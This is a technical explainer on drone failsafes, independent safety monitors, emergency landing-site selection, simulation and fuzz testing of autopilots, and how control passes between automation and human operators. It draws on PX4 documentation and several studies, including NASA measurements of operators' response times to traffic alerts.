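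One failsafe can also trigger another. PX4's development version plans the return route around geofences, but if it finds no such route, the drone flies straight home. Crossing a geofence on the way can then trigger termination, so a low-battery return can end in a deliberate crash. Whether termination happens depends on a safety setting that PX4's documents describe inconsistently, so a company that relies on termination has to test it. According to the failsafe guide, the company must change the setting before a geofence can shut down the drone, but according to the parameter list for version 1.17, the setting does not affect geofences.

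### A low battery, a headwind and people below

Suppose the drone from the headwind example is working 2 km from home in still air. It has 30% of its charge left, enough for 450 seconds of flight, and needs 227 seconds to fly home and land. Then an 8 m/s headwind picks up along the route home, and people gather in the street below. An empty field lies 600 m downwind.

| Choice | Time needed | Result |
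|---|---|---|
| Return | 560 s | Has to land about 440 m short of home |
| Hold | No fixed end | Uses up the charge for every other choice |
| Land in place | 60 s | Comes down among people |
| Divert to the field | 90 s | Lands with 24% left, farther from home |

PX4's response depends on the settings. With staged battery levels alone, nothing happens at first, because 30% is above all three defaults. If the company has selected the distance-aware return and the time estimate takes account of the new wind, events run as follows:

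1. The flight time left, 450 seconds, is less than the time needed, so the failsafe triggers.
2. The drone holds for five seconds while the operator can choose something else.
3. It turns for home at 4 m/s over the ground.
4. After about six minutes, the charge reaches the 5% emergency level, about 520 m from home.
5. Landing outranks returning, so the drone lands there, whoever is below.

If the company had also programmed the drone to land in winds of 8 m/s, landing would take priority at step 2 and the drone would come down among the people in the street.

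Diverting to the field is the best choice. PX4 does this automatically if the company has stored the field as a rally point and selected the return type that checks whether the drone has enough battery to get home. With those settings, the drone goes to the field because home is out of reach and the field is closer.

The drone could keep flying towards home for up to five minutes before diverting, in case the wind drops. Flying at 20 m/s, it would then reach the field with just enough charge to land. To keep a 10% reserve, it would have to turn after about three minutes. It could also hover briefly if there are people on the field, since ten seconds of hovering uses less than 1% of the charge.

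### Failsafes that change with the mission

The best failsafe also depends on what the drone is doing. Besides the ban on returning with a low battery, Agrawal and colleagues describe four situations from emergency response in which people should be able to influence what a DroneResponse drone does by itself:

- A drone that has found a person in a river compares the arrival time of the rescue boat with the time another drone would need to bring a flotation device. Rescuers can check on the video whether the person is conscious and whether branches block the drop.
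- Responders who know where the current traps people can direct the drones there, and the drones then fly lower or slower to get better images.
- An operator who is unsure about a sighting can ask for images from other heights and angles.
- If several drones report a victim where satellite reception is poor, a person can help determine whether they have all seen the same one, and choose which drone should follow.

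The US Navy's floating drone automatically switches off its return function once it has found a sailor overboard and no other help is near. The operator can switch the function back on. An automatic rule like this still works if the link fails, when nobody can change the drone's permissions.

The operator has limited time to reverse the decision. In the earlier example without wind, a drone 2 km from home had to start back with 25% of its charge left. If the rescue boat arrives when the drone has 15% left and the operator then switches the return back on, the flight home would use up the reserve and the drone could be lost.

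With the return switched off, the drone still has to land before the motors lose power, which in PX4 means setting the low-battery action to "land" instead of "warning". If the drone starts descending at 7% battery, with 105 seconds of power left, and takes a minute to land, 45 seconds of power remain. At 400 W, that is about 5 watt-hours, enough to run a 1 W beacon for five hours. The drone also has to float, because an ordinary drone that lands in place over water will be lost, leaving rescuers nothing to find.

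### When a whole swarm returns at once

Return to launch is safe only if the air on the way home is empty. Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* that simple return commands could themselves cause incidents as the airspace becomes more crowded. A swarm is the extreme case, because one problem, such as a broken transmitter or the strong wind at Docklands, can affect all its drones at once.

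During a mission, software keeps the drones apart by giving each its own place and height. A simple return to the take-off points removes this separation. Drones below the return height all climb to it and then fly straight lines, which cross unless the drones have kept the order in which they took off. A formation spread over hundreds of metres also converges on a much smaller area near the launch site. Position errors of 2 m hardly matter when drones are 20 m apart, but they can cause a collision when the take-off points are 2 m apart.

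If the drones share a landing pad, they also have to queue. At one minute per landing, the last of ten drones waits nine minutes, which uses 36% of a 25-minute battery. A low-battery failsafe may then make some of the waiting drones land immediately, descending through the rest of the queue.

Assigning each drone a different return height helps keep them apart. At 5 m intervals, ten drones need a band 45 m deep, but each still has to descend through the heights below its own. The company can also assign different rally points or stagger the start of the return. If each drone flies to the closest rally point, many may end up at the same one. For a light show over a cleared area, landing directly below can be safer than any return, provided no drone is above another.

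PX4 has a setting meant for cases such as several drones sharing one ground control station. If manual control fails while a person is steering a drone, the drone switches to an ordinary hold and raises no failsafe alarm. This avoids having many drones return and many alerts sound at once, but it only postpones the problem because the batteries keep draining.

### Independent safety monitors

Software that replans routes or uses a neural network can behave in more ways than engineers can test. An independent safety monitor limits the consequences by checking a few simple limits, such as the distance to a boundary. It is a small program that preferably runs on its own hardware. The complex software flies the drone as long as the drone stays well inside the limits. When the drone gets close to a limit, the monitor hands control to a simple backup that only brakes, lands or releases a parachute.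 Engineers can then focus their most thorough tests on the monitor and the backup.

The monitor must act early enough for the backup to succeed, allowing for the drone's stopping distance and errors in its position. If the position may be wrong by 5 m, the drone in the earlier example, which needs 30 m to react and stop from 15 m/s, must get the signal 35 m from the boundary. At 5 m/s, 10 m is enough, so a monitor that accounts for speed lets the drone work closer to the boundary when it flies slowly.

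Separate monitoring software gives little protection if it depends on the same faulty sensor as the controller. If the only GPS receiver is wrong by 50 m, both programs will place the drone 50 m from where it is. ASTM F3322-18, a standard for drone parachutes, requires an external trigger device. PX4 can take a signal from one, but this input is off by default. The signal also passes through the flight controller, which may itself have failed. A device wired directly to the parachute avoids that weakness.

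A monitor can also cause an accident by intervening when nothing is wrong. In *Unexpected Flight Termination/Lockdown*, a PX4 user reports that a drone shut down in flight and crashed after rolling past 60° for more than 0.3 seconds. The user believed the roll had triggered the shutdown and described the aggressive flying as mostly intended. PX4's current guide describes a check that compares the drone's tilt with the tilt the controller commanded and by default waits one second before triggering, so a deliberate steep turn should not set it off.

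PX4 also has a backup for drones that cruise on wings but can hover on rotors. If such a drone sinks or rolls too far in winged flight, it switches to its rotors. The company can block this switch above a chosen height, because a long descent on rotors could drain the battery and cause a crash.

### Choosing an emergency landing site

When no stored landing site is within reach, software can look for one with the drone's camera. The ground must be flat, firm, large enough and free of people. A single image is weak evidence of this, because vibration blurs it and a pond can look like a lawn.

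*Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes software that estimates the flatness, slope and obstacles of each part of the ground, and combines successive images to update the probability that it is safe to land there. The software rejects any area smaller than the drone's minimum landing radius and chooses the site most likely to be safe from the rest. During the descent, it steers by tracking visual features of the site.

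Suppose a site starts with even odds of being safe, and each favourable image is three times as likely if the site is safe as if it is not. After two such images the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. One equally strong unfavourable image lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%, so a single bad frame doesn't overturn the choice. But more images won't correct an error that repeats in every frame, such as mistaking a pond for a lawn. In laboratory flights and in simulation, drones using the method landed cautiously and stably.

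*Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) compared landing sites chosen by software with random ones, using still images and video of urban scenes. Landings succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials at the chosen sites and 45 to 86% at the random ones. The high success rate for some random landings suggests that part of the test was easy. The test also left out gusts and motor failures, which often cause emergencies, because the landings took place within recorded images.

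*Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) uses a general AI model instead. The drone sends the model photographs of several surfaces in a city, and the model selects the safest one for an emergency landing. Such a model might identify a school playground as flat but likely to fill with children. However, it has to answer within the remaining flight time, and if it runs on a remote computer, the drone cannot use it when the link is lost.

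Landing is difficult even when the drone is programmed to look for a specific target. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) used 150 simulated scenarios to test three versions of a system that lands a drone on a printed marker.

| Version | Successful landings | Collisions | Poor landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.67% | 71.33% | 4.00% |
| 2 | 42.00% | 48.67% | 9.34% |
| 3 | 84.00% | 3.33% | 12.67% |

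Most of the improvement came from better obstacle avoidance. Even the first version missed the marker only 4% of the time, so finding it was not the main problem. According to the study, poor landings became more common partly because of the new avoidance system, but they are recoverable. Even the best version failed in about one scenario in six, and an emergency site has no marker to guide the drone.

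### Testing failsafes before flight

Companies can test the decision logic without flying. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* runs the autopilot's own failsafe code in a web browser. The user enters the settings, switches on conditions such as a low battery and a lost link, and sees which action the autopilot takes. The simulation would show that a landing triggered by high wind overrides a return, but not whether the drone has enough charge to get home.

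A flight simulation also models the drone's motion and surroundings. DroneReqValidator, the platform by Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, lets developers specify wind at different heights, poor GPS reception and communication faults, then varies these conditions and checks the flight against safety rules. Developers can thus test conditions in which a company would not risk a real drone. They also need to check the simulator itself. According to PX4's *Simulate Failsafes*, some failsafes are off by default in its software simulation, so a simulated drone that ignores a fault may only have the wrong settings.

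Whether a response works can depend on its timing. SaFUZZ, a test system by Chambers and colleagues, runs many simulated flights and injects commands and faults at different times. In one set of tests, an operator switched the drone to position mode during an automatic take-off, which should have made it stop its mission and hover. The switch failed in all 20 runs with a delay of up to one second, and in 65% of runs with a delay of one to five seconds. It always worked with a delay of five to ten seconds.

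All the failures with the medium delay occurred while the autopilot was in its initial flight mode, before the mission software had taken control. A test that tried the switch only in mid-flight would have missed the fault. Twenty runs is also a small sample. If the true failure rate were one in ten, 20 runs would still show no failures about 12% of the time. SaFUZZ found several faults in the drone system that its developers had not noticed, and the team checked the results on real drones.

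The drone in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) hovers and searches for its landing marker if the marker disappears during the descent. The team added this response after observing real flights. The pipeline starts with software simulation, then tests the real flight controller, and then tests a complete drone on a safety line.

Companies also have to repeat the tests after a software update, because the same stored setting can have a new effect. In PX4 version 1.17, one parachute setting prevented take-off if the parachute system was missing or faulty, but in version 1.18 the same value only produces a warning. The update also switches off the motor-failure check on drones that used the old default. Version 1.18 includes a test kit that can run a complete simulated mission on the real flight controller, so a company can check such changes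 before flying the drone.

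## How control passes to a person and back

Failsafes can hold, land or recall a drone, but they can't judge whether a blurred shape is a missing child or plan an inspection around an unmapped crane. A person has to take over at least part of that work. A handover is a transfer of control or of a decision between the automation and a person, or between two people.

### What the operator takes over

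The smallest handover is a yes-or-no decision. The drone keeps flying itself, and the operator only judges whether, for example, an image shows a missing person. Setting a new route or goal takes more knowledge, because the operator has to consider obstacles, wind and battery charge. The operator can also change the flight mode, which alters how much the autopilot does by itself. In direct manual flight, the autopilot may do little more than keep the drone level.

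| What passes to the operator | What the autopilot still does | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decision | Flies the drone and carries out the answer | The evidence, and what happens after a yes, a no or no answer |
| New route or goal | Keeps the drone stable and follows the route | Obstacles, people, aircraft, wind and charge along the new route |
| Change of flight mode | Whatever the new mode includes | Speed, height, stick positions and what the sticks do in the new mode |
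| Direct manual flight | Little beyond stabilising the drone | All of the above, continuously, and which way the drone is facing |

An operator can also take over only part of the flying. In a simulation described by the Flight Safety Foundation, participants could use a throttle and joystick, change heading and altitude with on-screen buttons, or enter waypoints on a moving map. The buttons let them choose a direction without having to balance the aircraft.

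Manual flight is the hardest form of control to use from a distance. On a map with north at the top, a drone flying south moves left on the screen when the operator steers it to its right. Delay adds to the difficulty. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the command 0.2 seconds to return, a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 5 m in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. Such a delay matters much less when the operator sets a new waypoint than when they correct the steering near a wall.

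Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes Mary Cummings's framework, in which automation suits work that needs skills and rules, while people suit work that needs knowledge and expertise. This implies that an operator should usually give the drone a new goal and leave the flying to the autopilot.

Researchers call the knowledge an operator needs "situation awareness". It consists of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An operator who switches from one drone to another has to rebuild it. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a display designed to help with this, which was tested in a US Air Force simulation. The display rises to an artificial overview from about 12,000 feet and then descends to the second drone's camera view, instead of cutting straight to it.

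The fully automatic version of the aid takes 7.5 seconds. Despite the delay, the results suggested that the aid helps operators decide where to point the new camera, especially if they can control the overview themselves. Operators can usually wait that long during a search, but if a collision were 14 seconds away, the delay would use up about half the time left to respond.

### Approval before action, or action unless vetoed

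Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval, so a human is in the loop. Under management by exception, it acts (sometimes after a short pause) unless the operator objects, so a human is on the loop.

A simple calculation shows which is safer when the operator doesn't answer. Let q be the share of proposed actions that are correct, C<sub>m</sub> the harm from missing a correct action and C<sub>w</sub> the harm from taking a wrong one. If the operator fails to answer a share n of the proposals, the expected harm per proposal is nqC<sub>m</sub> under consent and n(1 − q)C<sub>w</sub> under exception. The n cancels out, so exception does less harm if

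qC<sub>m</sub> > (1 − q)C<sub>w</sub>

If 95% of proposals are correct, exception is safer unless a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. If only 4.5% are correct, as in the earlier example of false alarms, exception is safer only if a missed action does more than 21 times as much harm as a wrong one. Avoiding another aircraft probably meets the second condition, because an unnecessary detour does little harm and a collision can kill, but releasing a parcel probably does not, because a wrong release can injure someone and a missed one only delays a delivery.

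The calculation assumes that operators who answer judge equally well under both arrangements. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested how people perform by having 12 participants each supervise one, two and four simulated drones under manual control, consent and exception. For half of the participants, 5% of the automation's advice was wrong. Performance was clearly better under consent than under manual control or exception.

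Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, tested collision avoidance, where pilots have much less time to respond. Six pilots each flew a large simulated drone through busy airspace around Los Angeles and received instructions to climb or descend. They followed 74% of the instructions correctly when they edited waypoints by hand and 64% when they used a quick-entry panel. The rate was 90% in the exception condition, in which the software proposed the new altitude and the pilot could accept or reject it. If the pilot did neither within five seconds, the drone changed altitude anyway.

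Part of that advantage may come from the timeout, because the drone also complied when a pilot was still undecided. The experiment had no condition in which the software proposed an altitude and waited for approval, so it can't show whether exception is better than consent. Kenny and Fern argue that a person should stay on the loop partly because workload was lower under exception than under full automation, but their ratings hardly support this. Physical workload was only slightly lower under exception (2.2 versus 2.3), and time pressure was higher (4.4 versus 3.9).

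*Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences* compared consent and exception in a drone simulator, with pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. It found no significant differences. This is a reason not to treat the 2002 result as a general rule, though it does not prove that the two work equally well.

Imperfect advice can also slow operators down. In one experiment described by Ruff and Calhoun, operators who supervised one or three drones took longer to choose routes when automation was high, because they checked the work of an imperfect aid. An aid therefore saves time only if operators can check its proposals faster than they could work out an answer themselves.

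A company could follow the calculation and use consent for parcel releases and exception for collision avoidance, but mixing arrangements has its own risks. In another of the Air Force experiments, operators assigned tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a higher workload found further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. A request for a decision should therefore always show what will happen if the operator does nothing.

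Management by exception also does not remove the need for the operator's attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) modelled how long drones wait for their operator in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Management by exception should shorten the queues, but delays from lost situation awareness still reduced the number of drones one person could control in the model by 36%.

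### A manual takeover, step by step

Suppose a drone has lost its GPS position between two tall buildings, and the operator wants to fly it by hand to an open space. A safe takeover and return has six steps:

1. **Request.** The system alerts the operator to the fault, or the operator decides to step in. The autopilot keeps the drone as steady as it can in the meantime.
2. **Display of state.** The ground control station shows the drone's identity, height, speed, heading, charge and flight mode, and what the autopilot is trying to do.
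3. **Matching of controls.** The operator moves the sticks to positions that suit the drone's present motion and the mode it is about to enter.
4. **Confirmation.** The operator selects the new mode, and the station shows that the drone has accepted it. Until then, the operator should assume that the autopilot still has control.
5. **Stable flight.** The operator steadies the drone and checks with a small movement that it follows the sticks, then flies it to the open space.
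6. **Return to automation.** When the GPS position is back, the operator checks the remaining charge and the path back to the route, centres the sticks and selects the automatic mode. The operator then watches until the drone is following its route again.

Matching the controls is hard because the same stick position has different effects in different modes. In PX4's position mode, a drone with centred sticks brakes and holds its place. In PX4's stabilized mode, centred sticks only level the drone, which keeps drifting with its momentum and the wind. The throttle in this mode sets the motors' thrust directly.

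In stabilized mode, a small mismatch between the throttle setting and the thrust needed to hover quickly changes the drone's height. If the throttle gives 5% too much thrust, the drone climbs 25 m in ten seconds and is then rising at 5 m/s, ignoring air resistance. If the throttle is fully down and the motors give almost no lift, a drone at 30 m reaches the ground in about 2.5 seconds, which leaves the operator almost no time to notice and correct the mistake.

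### When the takeover causes the accident

Both mistakes have happened in the field. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 test flight in which one of the team's drones crossed a geofence. The remote pilot in command had not set any response to a crossing and had left the throttle slightly above neutral. The drone switched to stabilized mode, climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400, and flew off its route. The pilot lost track of where it was going and did not act in time.

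In the other case, the pilot took over by switching to stabilized mode with the throttle down. The drone swung from side to side while stabilizing and landed hard.

The team considers it short-sighted to blame the operator. By default, PX4 required the throttle to be fully down before the motors could start, but near neutral for a later takeover. The pilot therefore had to move it during take-off, while several drones were leaving the ground. Pilots almost always remembered to do this, but often left the throttle slightly out of position.

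A quick takeover can also prevent an accident. In August 2023, a wrong altitude reading sent one of the team's drones home alarmingly close to the ground, and the pilot had to take control immediately. Removing manual control would therefore eliminate one hazard but create another.

HIFuzz is the team's method for finding such hazards before they cause an accident. Like the SaFUZZ system described earlier, it varies what happens at different moments of a flight, but it concentrates on human actions, such as changing the mode, moving the throttle or stopping the motors. The tests have three levels:

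- Software imitates the person, and the drone is simulated.
- A real person uses a real handheld controller, but the drone is still simulated.
- A real person controls a real drone, after a safety review.

The team defined about 160,000 combinations of flight mode, flight phase, throttle position, wind and geofence setting. It ran 700 tests at the first level, grouped the results into nine clusters, and chose 29 tests for two researchers to repeat with a real controller. A phone app prompted the researcher acting as pilot when it was time for each action.

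Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic. This is not an estimate of how often takeovers fail, because the team had deliberately picked abnormal flights and borderline cases. The reviewers also disagreed at first about 12 of the 29. The individual results are more useful than the total:

- In three tests, the pilot used the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed immediately, one returned to launch, and one crashed after its automation had fought the pilot for control.
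- A drone that was climbing when the pilot selected stabilized mode kept going. It reached a height of 377 m and was more than 550 m away before the tester ordered it to land.
- The handheld controller let the pilot select a mode in which the drone no longer obeyed that controller.

The team sorted the problems into eight types. These include wrong stick positions, failsafes the operator forgot to set, mode changes without an alert, and mode changes at an unsuitable moment. The fight for control and the mode that locked out the controller were hazards the team had not known about.

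To fix the throttle problem, Chambers and colleagues changed the take-off software so that the throttle could stay in neutral from the start, and added an alert for any other position. This is better than a reminder because it removes a task from the busiest moment of the flight. A field test, the only one the team had completed, confirmed that the change worked. Because the app told pilots what to do in the simulated tests, those tests can't show how often pilots would make these mistakes unprompted, or how well they would recover.

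### From one person to another

Control also passes between people, for example at the end of a shift or when a supervisor hands a drone with a problem to a specialist. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) notes that flights beyond visual line of sight often involve such hand-offs. Its field data come from two pilots and three such flights, which is too few to show how well hand-offs work.

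Suppose a supervisor is overseeing ten drones and one develops a fault. The supervisor puts it in a hold and tells the specialist which drone it is, what has happened, how much charge is left and what the supervisor has already tried. The specialist checks the camera view and the controls, then says aloud, "I have control." The ground control station should then block the supervisor's commands to that drone, and the supervisor goes back to the other nine.

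Without such a block, two people can command the same drone. A sample test in *HIFuzz* sets up this situation in a 20-knot wind. The pilot raises the throttle during take-off and later selects stabilized mode, and a mission commander at another screen then orders a return to launch. Each may have a good reason to act but not know what the other has done. The paper's experiments covered only the pilot's actions, so they do not show how the system handles conflicting commands from two people.

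Transferring control to a specialist also takes time. If the supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice the fault and 20 to explain it, and the specialist needs 10 to check the view and controls, the first useful command comes after 35 seconds. In the earlier example of an aircraft detected at 2 km, the drone would stop being well clear after 20 seconds. A specialist can therefore help with a drone that is holding safely, but when an aircraft is approaching, only the supervisor or the automation has time to respond.

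The supervisor may also miss something on the other nine drones during those 25 seconds of noticing and explaining. If a second supervisor is on duty, it can be better to hand over the nine drones without problems, which need little explanation. The first supervisor, who already knows the tenth drone's problem, can then keep working on it.

### One drone by hand while the others fly on

An operator working alone has to deal with one drone while the automation handles the rest. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) designed a headset display for this in *FleetScape*. It shows a three-dimensional miniature of the site with every drone in it, alongside a flat map and a list of alerts. The drones inspect buildings automatically, and the operator can change the waypoints of one drone at a time or fly it by hand. The others carry on, resolve conflicts between their routes, and hold position or return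 if they have a serious fault.

When the operator takes manual control, the miniature centres on the chosen drone, and all the views mark it as manual. An earlier version also rotated the scene and followed the drone. This brought the operator to the drone faster, but test pilots lost their sense of the wider mission, so the team made the movement gentler. A drone returns to automatic inspection at the nearest surface after flying a route the operator has drawn.

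Six experienced pilots tested the display in seven-minute simulated inspections. The researchers paused each inspection three times, hid the display and asked them about the mission and the drones.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
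| Waypoints inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell sharply when the number of drones rose from five to ten, although they still had a fairly good picture of the whole mission. An operator in that position may know which building is nearly finished but not which drone has lost GPS. The lower output per drone with 15 drones is weaker evidence of overload, because the site had only 532 waypoints and 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 each.

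Pilots also intervened more often to improve the inspection with five drones than with 15, which they mostly left to the automation. One pilot took manual control only when the autopilot could not solve a problem, such as a lost GPS position, and returned the drone to automatic flight once it was in the open.

Xu and colleagues consider five to ten drones a realistic range. The test had no conventional display for comparison, so it can't show how much the miniature itself helped. It also left out the delays and dropouts of a real command link, which would make manual flight harder.

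### Taking hold of several drones in turn

*AITL-WING-HITL* (Kuru, Worthington and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one operator can take over several drones at once. The operator selects a drone on a live map of air traffic and steers it with a force-sensitive device called the WING. If two aircraft are in conflict, the software suggests which one to move. For example, it suggests moving the drone if the other aircraft has a crew, and generally the drone with more charge if both are uncrewed.

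The system has four main modes for working with a single drone: supervision, shared control, divided tasks and full manual control. In supervision, the drone can start shared control when it runs into difficulty. Moving between supervision and full control, in either direction, involves both the operator and the drone. The drone's collision avoidance is off while the operator has full control.

When the operator selects a drone, it stops following its planned route and keeps to the operator's last command. This lets the operator send one drone into a safe circle and turn to the next, but someone has to remember the first. A drone left on a straight course at 15 m/s travels 900 m in a minute. When the operator releases a drone, it takes the shortest path back to its route.

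In the simulated test, 23 university staff and students steered drones away from other aircraft with as small a detour as possible. Each of three scenarios came up twice. The benchmark was the automation's detour of 730 m.

| Scenario | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual control | 938 m | 837 m |
| Shared control, climbing or descending | 920 m | 892 m |
| Shared control, moving away from a climbing or descending aircraft | 924 m | 889 m |

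Only the improvement under full manual control was statistically significant. Participants found it hard to judge height on a flat map. Four of them had to repeat an episode they had failed, and the results exclude four other volunteers who did not finish, so the results may overstate how well the system works. Participants gave their lowest rating, 3.4 out of 5, to the statement that the system was easy to use and could support one person controlling several drones.

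Kuru and colleagues conclude that people can use the WING to fly close to the best path. But in every scenario the automation took a shorter detour than the average participant, so the test does not support handing ordinary collision avoidance to a person. The WING is meant for situations too complex for the automation, so testing its value would require conflicts that the automation fails to solve.

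### When a swarm should wait for a person

Drones that use language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draw conclusions from objects that no programmer anticipated, but they can also be confidently wrong. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a drone searching for someone who was riding a red bicycle finds a blue one. When the model was asked twice whether the blue bicycle was relevant, one answer was yes and the other was no.

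The CAIRN design determines when drones in a search swarm may act on a clue and when they have to wait for the operator. It keeps a probability for each search strategy, such as searching the water or the area around the missing person's last known position. If one strategy is clearly the most likely, a drone may act within it or switch to it without approval, but any other switch needs the operator's approval. If several strategies are about equally likely, drones may switch between them but have to notify the operator.

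When a clue supports a strategy with probability P, the new probability is

P<sub>new</sub> = (1 + γ)P / (1 + γP)

where γ is the strength of the clue. Suppose the area search stands at 65% and the water search at 12%, and a drone finds the missing girl's red hat in a lake. With a strength of 0.8, the water search rises to only 20% and the area search falls to 59%, so the operator has to approve the change. It would take three such clues for the water search to overtake the area search.

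CAIRN also considers the resources an action would use. A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, but it puts a more demanding inspection in a queue for the operator or the swarm's planner. Other language models check each plan for safety, legal and ethical problems, and the operator decides if the models disagree. Fixed limits on height, distance, geofences and battery reserve apply whatever the language models propose.

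This arrangement uses management by consent for major changes and management by exception for minor ones. Its weakness is that a clue's strength depends partly on the language model's own ratings of relevance and confidence. If the model misreads an object in a way that supports the leading strategy, and rates that reading with high confidence, a drone can act on the mistake without an operator's approval.

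The design was also slow in simulation. Each step that used the language model GPT-4o took 30 to 45 seconds, and five such steps come before the request to the operator, for a total of two and a half to almost four minutes. A newer model may be faster, but a process this long is better suited to choosing where to search and is too slow for avoiding a cable.

In the example mission, the operator approved the water search and a drone found the girl by the lake. Cleland-Huang and colleagues had placed the relevant clues along paths the missing person might have taken. They did not measure how well operators judged the requests. The simulation therefore shows that the rules can produce sensible requests, but it does not show whether a busy operator would answer them correctly and in time.

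## How quickly operators respond to alerts

The most detailed figures on response time come from the 2019 NASA simulation by Monk and colleagues, which used the yellow corrective and red warning alerts described earlier. Its pilots flew large drones, so its results apply only loosely to small ones.

### One, three and five aircraft

The participants were active-duty military drone pilots who had flown drones for an average of about 1,700 hours. The abstract lists 16 pilots and the method section lists 15; the statistical tests are consistent with 15. Each pilot flew three 40-minute runs, with one, three and five aircraft, in varying order. The simulated aircraft behaved like the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, and flew at 5,000 to 12,000 feet in busy airspace. Pilots sent them to circle over points of interest for four or five minutes each, worked through checklists and answered chat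 messages.

Six other aircraft came into conflict with the drones in each run. Pilots heard an alert for any of their drones, but the map showed the threat only for the drone they had selected. If another drone was in danger, they had to click on it before they could see the traffic around it and steer it. Response time was measured up to the moment they sent the first avoidance manoeuvre.

| Drones per pilot | Warning alerts | Corrective alerts | Average of the two |
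|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 s | 15.7 s | 12.1 s |
| 3 | 10.1 s | 19.9 s | 15.0 s |
| 5 | 11.2 s | 19.2 s | 15.2 s |
| All runs | 10.0 s | 18.3 s | 14.1 s |

Corrective alerts were twice as common as warnings, so a typical conflict probably took a little longer than the last column suggests.

Response times rose between one drone and three mostly because pilots with three drones sometimes faced threats to two at once. When there was only one threat, the number of drones made no significant difference. Pilots responded to a threat to the selected drone in 12 to 13 seconds whether they had one drone or five, and took two or three seconds longer if they had to switch to another drone.

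When two threats arrived together, pilots usually dealt with the drone they had selected first, which took about 17 seconds. They responded to the second threat after 29.9 seconds on average. Some did not know about the second threat until its alert rose to a warning and a new sound played. Afterwards, pilots asked for more distinct sounds for when several drones are in danger.

A corrective alert leaves pilots time to call air traffic control before manoeuvring, so the 18.3-second response time probably includes a radio call in many cases. The longer times for corrective alerts therefore do not show that pilots noticed them later. An operator of small drones who does not have to make such a call might respond sooner.

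Pilots flying one drone lost well clear separation in none of 86 conflicts, those flying three in one of 90, and those flying five in two of 89. Only one of the three losses, with five drones, came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilot turned back towards the route too soon. Three losses are too few to show that larger fleets are less safe. If the true rate were 2.2% for every fleet size, 86 conflicts would contain no losses about one time in seven.

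Fleet size had a clearer effect on tasks that no alert announced. The system played no sound when a conflict was over, and pilots with five drones took 70 seconds to send a drone back to its route, compared with 46 seconds for pilots with one. Drones also kept circling over points they had finished with, for an extra 16 seconds when pilots had one drone, 76 with three and 214 with five. These delays were harmless, and pilots may have accepted some deliberately. But they suggest that the alerts kept responses to traffic quick, since the same busy pilots let other tasks wait for minutes.

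Several features of the test favoured quick responses. A conflict came every seven minutes on average, and the pilots had to resolve several practice conflicts before each run. They knew what the alerts meant and expected to hear them, whereas a delivery operator may go weeks without meeting another aircraft. The results agree with an earlier NASA study of pilots who each controlled one drone, in which responses took about 10 seconds for warnings and 18 for corrective alerts. That study tested similar alerts, so the agreement does not show how people respond to rare ones.

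The low rate of losses of well clear also depended on the long-range sensors, which normally allowed a warning to begin about 25 seconds before a loss. An operator who responds in 10 seconds then has 15 seconds left for the manoeuvre.

### Comparing response times with time budgets

To illustrate which events a person could respond to quickly enough, suppose that operators of small drones respond as quickly as these pilots. The longest response time an event allows is its time budget minus the time needed for detection, the alert, the command and the manoeuvre.

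In the earlier head-on encounter, the drone detected the other aircraft 29 seconds before a collision. After allowing one second each for detection, the alert and the command, and five for the manoeuvre, the operator had 12 seconds to respond in time to stay well clear, or 21 seconds to respond in time to avoid a collision.

In the earlier battery example, the drone had six minutes of flight left and was four minutes from base. If the autopilot waits ten seconds before it raises the alert, and the alert and the command take one second each, the operator has 108 seconds to respond.

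The table compares these limits with the times Monk and colleagues measured.

| Measured response | Staying well clear (12 s) | Avoiding a collision (21 s) | Returning on low battery (108 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alerts, 10.0 s | 2.0 s to spare | 11.0 s to spare | 98 s to spare |
| One drone, 12.1 s | 0.1 s late | 8.9 s to spare | 96 s to spare |
| Three drones, 15.0 s | 3.0 s late | 6.0 s to spare | 93 s to spare |
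| Five drones, 15.2 s | 3.2 s late | 5.8 s to spare | 93 s to spare |
| Corrective alerts, 18.3 s | 6.3 s late | 2.7 s to spare | 90 s to spare |
| Second of two threats, 29.9 s | 17.9 s late | 8.9 s late | 78 s to spare |

The first row fits the encounter best, because an aircraft detected 20 seconds before the loss of well clear would set off a warning immediately. The average operator would then respond with only two seconds to spare. If response times were normally distributed with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of four, 31% would be longer than 12 seconds and 0.3% longer than 21. Very slow responses are usually more common than a normal distribution predicts, so the 0.3% is probably too low.

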